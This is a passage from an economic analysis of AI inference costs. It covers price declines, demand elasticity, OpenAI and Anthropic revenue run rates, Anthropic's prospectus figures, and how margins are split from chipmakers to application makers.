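| List price per token across models, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 40% (1.7-fold) |
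| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | *The Price of Progress* | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, including different settings | Roodman | 92% (13-fold) |

The estimates describe different customers. Zhu's 40% covers all models on sale, including many that a careful shopper would ignore. Roodman's 92% is what a customer could get by switching to the cheapest adequate model and setting whenever a better deal appeared. Most businesses fall in between, since changing models means testing again and sometimes rewriting instructions.

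Shopping around does not explain the whole gap. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell by just 37% a year for a modest level and 57% for a higher one. His figures cover a different period from Roodman and Emberson's and leave out any savings from models that need fewer tokens per question. His main estimate also stops in July 2026, just as OpenAI was cutting the price of Luna. Zhu says he cannot test Roodman and Emberson's result with his data, partly because he has token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest for a given level of performance.

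Some of the apparent fall in prices may also come from benchmark questions leaking into training data, which raises a model's score above its true ability. A cheap model trained on the questions would then seem to match an expensive older one that was not. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with such leaks. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall in prices from 40% to 29% a year in his main analysis and from 53% to 30% in another. The same problem could affect any study that uses public benchmarks, including Roodman's, though Zhu did not test how much.

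### The cost of finished work

Most customers want a finished piece of work, and the models' fees are only part of its cost, as a reader named Mira pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. Production work also requires retries, software to manage the model, ways to check its output and often a person to approve it. Mira expects the combined cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. For example, if the model's share of a task's cost falls tenfold, from $5 to 50 cents, but an employee still spends $10 worth of time checking the result, the total falls by only 30%, from $15 to $10.50.

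The evidence on practical tasks is also thinner than the evidence on exams. According to an earlier abstract of *The Price of Progress*, the price of a given level of performance fell considerably on GPQA Diamond, but the trend was uncertain on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. Zhu tried to estimate the cost per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, and had to assume that it was the same in every earlier month. He has withdrawn the per-task result that he reported in an earlier version of his paper.

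Results from Artificial Analysis are more encouraging. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, with about a third of the weight on agents completing multi-step tasks, and records each model's cost per task. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from the small scientific software company CatalystNeuro, Benjamin Dichter used these data to track the cost of a single level of capability. That level cost $1.22 a task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. At Roodman's average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 4-fold. Dichter's figure covers one chosen level over a half-year that included Luna's price cut, so it doesn't establish a trend, but the index is closer to agents' work than a multiple-choice exam is. Dichter also found that the decline was accelerating.

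Even here, the cost covers only running the model on test problems with known answers. An employer also has to pay to check whether the work is right.

### What customers actually paid

Unlike list prices and benchmark costs, OpenRouter's records show what customers actually paid, at least on that marketplace. The average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. It fell the most for customers whose software behaved like an agent, from $1.00 per million tokens in the week of January 5 to $0.12 in the week of November 9. For those who behaved like human users, it fell from $0.82 to $0.41 over the same period.

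Most of that fall may have come from changes in what customers bought. Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in early December 2025 and 78% a year later, yet closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money. Those figures imply that a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of equal intelligence. If the tenfold ratio held all year, the move to open-weight models would have cut the average price by about 59% even if no provider had changed its prices.

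Caching also made a large difference. OpenRouter reports that an uncached input token costs customers nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much. At those relative prices, the rise in cached input from about 60% to almost 90% of agents' tokens would roughly halve their average price per token. Together, the two effects would lower the price by about 80%, close to the 84% drop that OpenRouter observed. The calculation is rough because agents were a minority of the traffic in January, but it suggests that list-price cuts had a fairly small role.

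It also points to a change in how customers behave. In a November 2025 talk, the economist Andrey Fradkin, one of the researchers on the Demirer paper, reported that prices weighted by use had stayed relatively flat even though the price per unit of intelligence had fallen (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). Customers at that time were taking the benefit of progress as better models at the same price. In 2026 a growing share of OpenRouter's traffic went to cheaper models instead. This switching is good for customers and increases the number of tokens used, but it brings in less money per token, which counts somewhat against Benaich's argument.

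### Does a lower price increase spending?

Benaich's argument needs customers to respond to lower prices by spending more in total. Economists describe the response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. For large changes, they calculate it with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

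Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a price cut raises spending if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Suppose a price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41% more and spend 29% less. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much. People in AI often call the last case the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

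Dichter gives an example of how cheaper AI creates new demand. His company wanted to know how often scientists reuse datasets from a public archive, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. In August, the job cost a little over $100 with a model that had been at the frontier in the spring. In March, the same quality would have cost several thousand dollars, and the company would have examined only a sample. The lower price increased the number of papers the model read, but it may not have increased spending. If a sample would have cost $300 in March, the AI provider earned less from the full study than it would have from the sample.

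A simple calculation seems to show that overall demand for AI is highly elastic. The combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in eight months, from about $30 billion to $105 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, splits the later figure into $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. At Roodman's rate, the price of a fixed level of performance falls about 5.5-fold in eight months. If customers spent 3.5 times as much at prices 5.5 times lower, they must have bought about 19 times as much. The implied elasticity is ln(19) ÷ ln(5.5), or about 1.7.

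That would be good news for anyone building data centers, but the calculation does not measure how customers respond to prices, because it attributes all revenue growth to lower prices. During the same months, developers released better models and new agents, and more people learned to use them. These changes increased demand at any given price, which economists call a shift in the demand curve.

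The mistake becomes obvious when other estimates of the price take the place of Roodman's:

| Estimate of the price fall | Fall over eight months | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, 13-fold a year | 5.5-fold | 1.7 |
| *The Price of Progress*, 5- to 10-fold a year | 2.9- to 4.6-fold | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Zhu, 40% a year, adjusted for capability | 1.4-fold | 4.7 |
| Zhu, 7% a year, same models | 1.05-fold | about 28 |

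The less prices fell, the more sensitive to price customers appear, because the formula attributes the same revenue growth to a smaller price change. An elasticity of 28 is absurd. Zhu's capability-adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026, which covers most of the eight months, and the formula gives no meaningful result when prices don't fall.

Roodman's price and the companies' revenue also cover different products. The price is the lowest any company charges for last year's performance, while much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from their newest models. Many of their customers also pay a monthly subscription, which doesn't automatically fall when tokens get cheaper. When OpenAI reduced Sol's price in August, it left the usage allowances in its main subscription plans unchanged.

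The best direct estimate of elasticity is much lower. Using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities "just above one" and concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 5.5-fold fall in price would raise revenue by about 19%. The two companies' revenue rose by 250%, so almost all the growth would have to come from something else, most plausibly better models and products.

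Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, and there are good reasons to think that the long-run response is larger. Companies need time to notice a lower price, think of a new use and build software for it. The data also predate 2026, when agents came to dominate OpenRouter's traffic, and agents can use up cheap tokens far more easily than a person typing questions can. The true elasticity could well be above 1.1. But if it is near 1, falling prices alone barely change revenue, and growth depends on developers continuing to offer models that customers want more than last year's.

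A sudden change in the price of one model would be better evidence. When OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the model stayed the same, so a researcher could compare its use in the weeks before and after. Use would have to rise fivefold for OpenAI to earn as much from Luna as before. This test still has two problems. OpenAI chose when to make the cut, apparently with a competitor in mind, and many of Luna's new users would come from DeepSeek and other rivals, which would increase OpenAI's sales without adding much to total spending on inference.

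## What the revenue figures measure

Benaich's third premise is that revenue is growing along with the use of AI. His evidence is the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from about $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. These figures are annualized projections. The two companies probably took in around $40 billion during those eight months.

### Where the $105 billion comes from

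In *An update on AI's most important number*, published by Epoch AI on August 27, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) added OpenAI's revenue run rate of more than $40 billion to Anthropic's of $65 billion. Neither company had published its accounts, and the news reports behind both numbers relied on unnamed people. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one person, who put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's run rate on August 13, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) gives the same figure. According to 鲍's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the run rate had grown by more than 20% in July.

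The starting figure is more reliable because it comes from the companies. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said its run rate was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's was $9 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

Both companies have grown since August. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion in late September, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on people familiar with the company's finances. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on October 31, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

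| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion | about $30 billion |
| Around the end of March 2026 | – | $30 billion | about $55 billion |
| Late May | – | $47 billion | – |
| End of July to mid-August | over $40 billion | over $65 billion | about $105 billion |
| End of September | nearly $70 billion | about $71 billion | about $140 billion |
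| End of October | – | about $81 billion | – |

The September total is less certain than the August one because it would require OpenAI to have grown by about 75% in under seven weeks. At July's already fast pace of 20% a month, $40 billion would have become only about $53 billion. Mills attributes the growth to business sales, which had more than doubled since July, so a real acceleration is possible. But software companies generally use "annual recurring revenue" for subscriptions under contract, while the August reports were about a run rate, so some of the increase may come from a different way of counting.

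Growth may also have slowed during the year. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take this literally. The slowdown is clearer at Anthropic, whose run rate more than tripled in the first quarter but rose by about 25% between the end of July and the end of October.

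The growth in 2026 may have been a single spurt. In late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, coding agents became good enough for many companies to pay for them. Something similar happened after the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. You and Bye also consider the alternative, that each large improvement in the models starts a new wave of adoption. A few months of slower growth at one company is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

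### From a run rate to money received

A run rate of $30 billion means that customers are paying $2.5 billion a month. At $105 billion they are paying $8.75 billion a month. To find what they paid in between, suppose that the run rate grows by the same percentage every month, from R₀ to R₁, over a period of T years. The revenue received is then:

T × (R₁ − R₀) ÷ ln(R₁ ÷ R₀)

With T = 8/12, R₀ = $30 billion and R₁ = $105 billion, the result is about $40 billion. If the run rate had instead risen by the same number of dollars each month, it would be $45 billion. Either way, the companies received less than half of the $105 billion headline figure, because customers paid at that rate only at the end of the period.

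A company whose sales triple within a year can honestly quote its run rate, which is a better guide to its present size than last year's revenue. But the run rate should not be compared with actual annual spending, such as the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, as if customers had already paid that amount.

Run rates also depend on how each company calculates them. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. If usage brought in $5 billion in 28 days and subscriptions $1.33 billion in a month, the run rate would be $65 billion plus $16 billion, or $81 billion. An extra $500 million of usage in those 28 days, perhaps from a few customers finishing large projects, would add $6.5 billion to the run rate even if it never happened again.

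According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share offering that holidays can distort the figure and that nobody outside the company has verified it. The figure can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates these customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months.

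### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and sold shares in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus contains the first detailed accounts from either company. The accounts follow US accounting rules, which require a company to count revenue when it delivers the service.

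A prospectus normally includes audited accounts for earlier full years, but Anthropic's interim statements for 2026, the period that matters here, are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has ruled on the prospectus's accuracy. But a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than leaked ones.

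| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | $18.9 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46.2 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $67.8 billion |

The accounts provide a check on the earlier run rates. If Anthropic's run rate grew steadily from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, the formula gives revenue of about $4.4 billion, close to the $4.7 billion in the accounts. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which is between the $65 billion that Reuters' source gave for the end of July and the $71 billion for the end of September. The source seems to have been right, and the accounts support the figure for Anthropic's share of the $105 billion.

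OpenAI's part of the total has no such support. By August the company had filed for its own share offering, but the filing was confidential, so its figure still depends on internal messages and unnamed people.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue also grew by less in the summer ($5.4 billion) than in the spring ($6.8 billion). The run rate's $10 billion jump in October suggests that growth picked up again, though a run rate based on 28 days can exaggerate one strong month. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the company's warning about revenue in its prospectus: "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all."

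The accounts also bear on Benaich's second premise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, the same level of use would have brought in about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, so they lowered revenue by only 3.4%. Customers' use, valued at the old prices, grew by about 52%. Such a small price cut could hardly have caused that much growth, even if demand is fairly sensitive to price. The figure leaves out improvements in quality, but it is further evidence that better products did more for revenue than lower prices.

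### What the total includes

Benaich notes that the $105 billion covers the two companies' whole businesses, including subscriptions, coding products and APIs. The figure therefore does not measure inference revenue, although his essay uses it to show that inference is a vast business.

Anthropic's revenue is a fairly close measure of demand for its inference. Usage-based sales made up 80% of that revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Most of these sales are payments for tokens, so they rise and fall with the amount of inference customers buy.

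Subscription revenue tracks computing use less closely. Someone who pays a monthly fee and never opens the app brings in revenue without using any computing, while a heavy user on the same plan may use more computing than the fee covers. The report also lists a new advertising business among the sources of OpenAI's growth. Advertisers pay for the attention of people who may be using inference for free.

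The total also leaves out a lot of inference. Google runs its own models in its own products, and many companies run open-weight models themselves or buy access from smaller providers. The research newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue run rate at about $175 billion in June, after removing double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to receive more than half of that. Nobody has published a figure for inference alone, and the $105 billion could be too high or too low as an estimate of it, because some known errors inflate the figure and others reduce it.

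### Gross and net sales

The two companies also count some sales differently. Many businesses buy models through a cloud company where they already have an account. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model, and Amazon keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. The developer receives $80 either way, but it reports $100 in sales and a $20 cost if it records gross revenue, and only $80 in sales if it records net revenue.

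Under accounting rules, how much revenue a company records from a sale depends on whether it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that does is the "principal" and records the full price. A company that only arranges the sale, or supplies the seller, records what it receives. Two developers with different contracts can therefore record revenue differently and both follow the rules.

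According to You and Bye, Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI records only its own share. This inflates Anthropic's revenue compared with OpenAI's. The effect could be large, since Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 20% of these sales, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its revenue from $65 billion to about $59 billion and the combined total to about $99 billion. If they kept 30%, the combined total would be about $95 billion.

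The difference is too small to cast doubt on the claim that revenue is growing fast, but it could change which company is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level by their own figures at the end of September, so OpenAI would probably have been larger if both had counted the same way. Adding up revenue across the industry also risks counting the cloud companies' share twice, because a gross figure for Anthropic already includes it.

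### Whether the revenue recurs

Benaich's first premise is that agents create recurring demand, and Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence about this. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, which means that its customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together paying about nine times as much as they had been. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900.

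Anthropic's growth doesn't depend on a stream of new customers who try the product once and leave, but Franzen notes that much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments. A company that pays by the token can cut its bill in an afternoon by limiting its employees' use or sending easy work to a cheaper model. Customers of traditional subscription software have less freedom to do this, which is one reason investors treat recurring revenue from that software as almost guaranteed.

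The revenue is also concentrated among a few buyers. The top five customers supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan. Revenue over that period was $33.2 billion, so they paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them built its own model or moved to a competitor, the run rate would visibly drop within a month.

### Growth among startups

Benaich argues that fast revenue growth extends beyond the two labs, citing the preliminary second-quarter data from Standard Metrics. The gap between AI-native companies, which were built around AI, and those that added it to existing software also appears among larger companies. The table shows year-over-year growth at the 75th percentile.

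| Company's annualized revenue | AI-native | Added AI to existing software |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $20 million | 256% | 90% |
| Above $20 million | 172% | 53% |

Growth at the 75th percentile is faster than typical, since three quarters of the companies grew more slowly. A company with revenue of $5 million that grew at the 75th-percentile rate for its group would reach $17.8 million if it were AI-native and $9.5 million if it had added AI.

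A group with a higher upper quartile can even have a lower median. In an invented example, five AI-native companies grow by −10%, 20%, 40%, 256% and 400%, and five others by 30%, 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. The upper quartiles are 256% and 90%, as in the real data for smaller companies, but the medians are 40% and 50%. The real medians may well favor AI-native companies. Startup investors have good reason to look at the upper quartile, since most of their profit comes from a few big successes. A median would be more useful for judging how widely the growth has spread.

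This comparison gives little support to Benaich's suspicion that adopting AI causes faster growth, because both groups have adopted AI. It compares companies that built a product around AI with companies that added AI to an older one.

Even for that narrower question, the groups probably differed from the start. AI-native companies are mostly young, and young companies grow faster in percentage terms. Sorting by revenue removes only part of this difference, since a company with $1.5 million in sales falls into the same band as one with $19 million. Investors have also been eager to fund AI startups, and the money pays for salespeople and discounts that would raise revenue whatever the product was. In the other group, some managers may have added AI because their growth was already slowing. Failed startups also tend to drop out of this kind of data, which makes growth look higher in any group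 where failure is common.

A fairer test would follow software companies of similar age and size for a few years before and after some of them added AI, and see whether those companies' growth changed relative to the rest. Benaich's suspicion is plausible, because a product that does more work can sell for a higher price. But the Standard Metrics data would look much the same if AI had simply attracted the most ambitious founders and most of the available money.

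### What buyers report

Sales figures show that customers are willing to pay, but not that they benefit. The largest estimate of their spending comes from *2026* (2026), an annual study by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. It puts businesses' spending on deploying generative AI at $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier and $1.7 billion in 2023.

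The $177 billion also seems to be an annual rate. Menlo estimates that the leading labs receive 69% of it, or about $122 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, and OpenAI's was probably lower, since its run rate passed $40 billion only in the summer. The labs therefore cannot have received close to $122 billion from businesses in the past year. An annual rate of $122 billion in September is believable, because OpenAI and Anthropic then had a combined run rate of about $140 billion, including revenue from consumers. If Menlo's $33 billion for 2025 is a full-year total, the 5.4-fold growth calculated from the two figures is too high.

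Estimates of this kind can also count the same revenue twice. Menlo Ventures values the market for AI applications at $77.3 billion, including $34 billion for coding tools. If a customer pays a coding startup $10 and the startup pays $6 of that to Anthropic for the model, adding the two companies' sales gives $16, although the customer spent only $10. The researcher has to subtract the $6 to get the correct total.

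AI adoption appears much more gradual in surveys that count companies than in estimates that count dollars. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The 2025 State of AI Report gave a higher overall figure of 44%, even though it counted only businesses that pay for AI. That figure came from Ramp customers, who were probably much more likely to use AI than US businesses in general.

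In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%, while spending on AI multiplied. Of the available evidence, this is the hardest to reconcile with treating AI revenue as proof of benefit.

The two facts are compatible, partly because a survey counts every company equally while spending is concentrated in a few. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the year to September. If those companies doubled their use, Anthropic's revenue would rise by billions of dollars, but the survey results would hardly change. A yes-or-no question also misses growth in the benefit to companies that already answer "yes". A company whose profit rose by 1% because of AI last year and by 5% this year would give the same answer both times.

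Those explanations make the flat 37% less damaging, but most companies in the survey still could not point to an effect on profit, and it is hard to see why they would keep increasing their budgets for years without one. Menlo Ventures found that 55% of AI spending did not come out of existing budgets for software or labor. Menlo takes this as a sign that AI is creating new value, but it also means that this spending has not yet replaced another cost, so the buyers will need extra sales or better products to recoup it.

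## Who keeps the money from inference

Several companies usually share what a customer pays for AI, and each has to cover its costs from the part it keeps. Benaich argues that companies either "die trying to get to the frontier" or "live long enough to serve inference". He doesn't develop the point, but it implies that a company that has failed to build the best models can support itself by running models. Whether it can depends on what tokens cost to produce and how many other companies can sell the same ones.

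### Following a payment

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI tool that reviews contracts. The company that makes the tool buys tokens from a model developer, which rents computing from a cloud operator, which buys chips. In this invented example, each company passes on part of what it receives:

| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
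| Model developer | $60 | $35 | $25 |
| Cloud operator | $35 | $20 | $15 |
| Chipmaker | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| Makers of memory and other parts | $5 | – | $5 |
| Total | $220 | | $100 |

The five companies report $220 of revenue between them, although the law firm spent only $100. Only the amounts they keep can be added together, and each company still has to pay staff and other overheads from its share.

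Real payments are harder to trace. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also resell its models through their cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of the three or how much it sells through each. Google also develops its own models and runs them on its own chips, so it can keep money that another developer would pay to suppliers.

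A cloud operator buys chips before customers use them, so the $20 in the table is a share of an earlier purchase. If the customers never arrive, the operator takes the loss while the chipmaker keeps what it was paid.

### The cost of a million tokens

The unit cost of inference is the hourly price of a chip divided by the number of tokens it serves in an hour. If a chip costs H dollars an hour, generates r tokens a second when busy, and is busy for a fraction u of the time, a million tokens cost:

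1,000,000 × H ÷ (3,600 × r × u)

A chip that costs $3 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens a second produces 7.2 million tokens an hour in constant use, at a cost of $0.42 per million. If it is busy only 40% of the time, it produces 2.88 million tokens an hour and the cost rises to $1.04 per million. The table shows what else can change the cost. All the prices and speeds are illustrative, and the three cases with different numbers of users take their speeds from the earlier example of a chip reading 160 gigabytes of weights.

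| Case | Chip price per hour | Tokens per second | Time in use | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3 | 2,000 | 100% | $0.42 |
| Chip often idle | $3 | 2,000 | 40% | $1.04 |
| One user at a time | $3 | 100 | 100% | $8.33 |
| 50 users in a batch | $3 | 5,000 | 100% | $0.17 |
| Five users, each with ten times as much text | $3 | 500 | 100% | $1.67 |
| Newer chip | $6 | 6,000 | 100% | $0.28 |
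| Model half the size | $3 | 4,000 | 100% | $0.21 |

Batching reduces the cost per token the most, but agents' long contexts take away much of the saving because fewer users fit in each batch. A token costs ten times as much in a batch of five users as in a batch of 50.

A newer chip can be cheaper to use even at twice the rent. In the table, it produces three times as many tokens, which cuts the cost per token by a third. Anyone renting out the older chip would then have to lower its price from $3 to $2 an hour to compete. Recent hardware has improved especially quickly at running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold.

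A smaller model costs less to run because the chip fetches less data for each token. Halving the model's size can roughly double its speed when fetching the weights is the bottleneck, though customers may pay less for the answers.

Idle time is expensive because most of the cost of computing is fixed. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Switching off a chip at night saves some electricity, but most of the cost remains. A provider needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, so some sit idle in quieter hours. Discounts for work that can wait help fill those hours.

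A drop in use or price can wipe out a provider's profit. Suppose a provider has the costs in the starting case and sells output at $1.20 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's Luna after the July cut. It keeps 65% of the price when its chips are always busy and 13% when they are busy 40% of the time. If a competitor then forces it to cut the price by 20%, to $0.96, it loses money at 40% use. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, likewise says that price cuts reduce a provider's margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips makes up for them.

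The calculation covers only output. Chips process input more efficiently, which is one reason Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models. Actual unit costs are mostly secret. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's prospectus omits both the number of tokens it processed for customers and the cost per token. They want regulators to require both figures, much as oil companies have to report what a barrel costs to produce.

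### Margins from the chip to the application

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research and other overheads. By this measure chipmaking has been very profitable. NVIDIA's gross margin was about 75% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to its annual accounts. NVIDIA has to share some of its revenue from the boom with memory makers, since high-bandwidth memory now makes up 63% of AI chips' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

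Neoclouds can report similar margins while being much less profitable, so gross margin is a poor guide to whether they can pay for their chips. In the prospectus for its 2025 share offering, CoreWeave reported 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion and a direct cost of revenue of about $0.5 billion, a gross margin of 74%. But that direct cost left out most of the depreciation on its chips, the yearly charge that spreads their purchase price over their useful life. After depreciation and other operating costs, its operating margin was 17%, and interest on its debt exceeded its operating profit.

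Anthropic's accounts give the best view of a model developer, though they do not settle its gross margin. The company compares its revenue with its total spending on computing and infrastructure, which includes research and training. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that in the last quarter of 2025 it earned about 67 cents for each dollar of this spending. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives figures for 2026 from which the following quarterly results can be worked out:

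| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Revenue left after computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | 28% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 52% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | 42% |

If computing were Anthropic's only direct cost, its gross margin would be at least the figure in the last column, since removing research and training from the computing bill would raise the margin. Other direct costs, such as cloud marketplaces' fees, could lower it.

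Outside estimates of Anthropic's gross margin differ widely. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) put it at about 44% for the second quarter. That implies direct costs of about $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing, so the estimate looks low unless marketplace fees were large. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic counts the marketplaces' share as revenue, so the fees must be among its costs. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) gives a much higher figure of 85%. If that were the gross margin for that quarter, direct costs would have been only $1.7 billion, and more than two thirds of the computing bill would have gone to something other than serving paying customers.

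The fall in the third quarter had more to do with how Anthropic bought computing than with prices. Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much customers will want. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long ones, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo. If the premium was 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and revenue per dollar of computing would have been about $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. The weaker margin may therefore be temporary, if Anthropic can replace the short-term capacity and still has customers for it when the long contracts begin.

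OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue of $10.0 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story based on investor documents. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, so the full operating loss was at least $13.5 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic, by contrast, made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue in the same quarter. That figure also excludes share-based pay, as well as some charitable donations.

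The $10.0 billion also casts doubt on the annual revenue of nearly $70 billion attributed to OpenAI in late September. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October. That figure would lower the two companies' combined run rate at the end of the summer from $140 billion to about $120 billion.

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, takes these figures from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

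Application makers can spend more on serving customers than they earn in sales. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information. It spent $1.23 on serving customers for every dollar of sales, although its revenue was growing fast. Some startups report higher gross margins by counting part of their inference bill as marketing. Suppose a company has sales of $100 and spends $80 on inference, $30 of it for people on free trials. Its gross margin is 20% if it counts all the inference as a direct cost and 50% if it counts the trials as marketing, but it has the same amount of money left either way.

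### Is training a one-off cost?

A model developer can make money on every answer and still lose money overall. For example, a developer with revenue of $100 million that spends $40 million on serving customers, $90 million on research and training, and $20 million on everything else would have a gross margin of 60% but lose $50 million. If its margin and other costs stayed the same, it would break even at revenue of about $183 million, because 60% of that would cover the $110 million it spends on research, training and everything else.

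Optimists about the labs therefore treat training as an investment in growth. On this view, each model is a separate project, and a company that keeps starting larger projects will show losses even if every one of them pays off. Suppose each model earns back twice its training cost in the following year, after the cost of serving it, and the developer spends four times as much on each new model as on the last:

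| Year | Earned from the previous model | Spent on training the next | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
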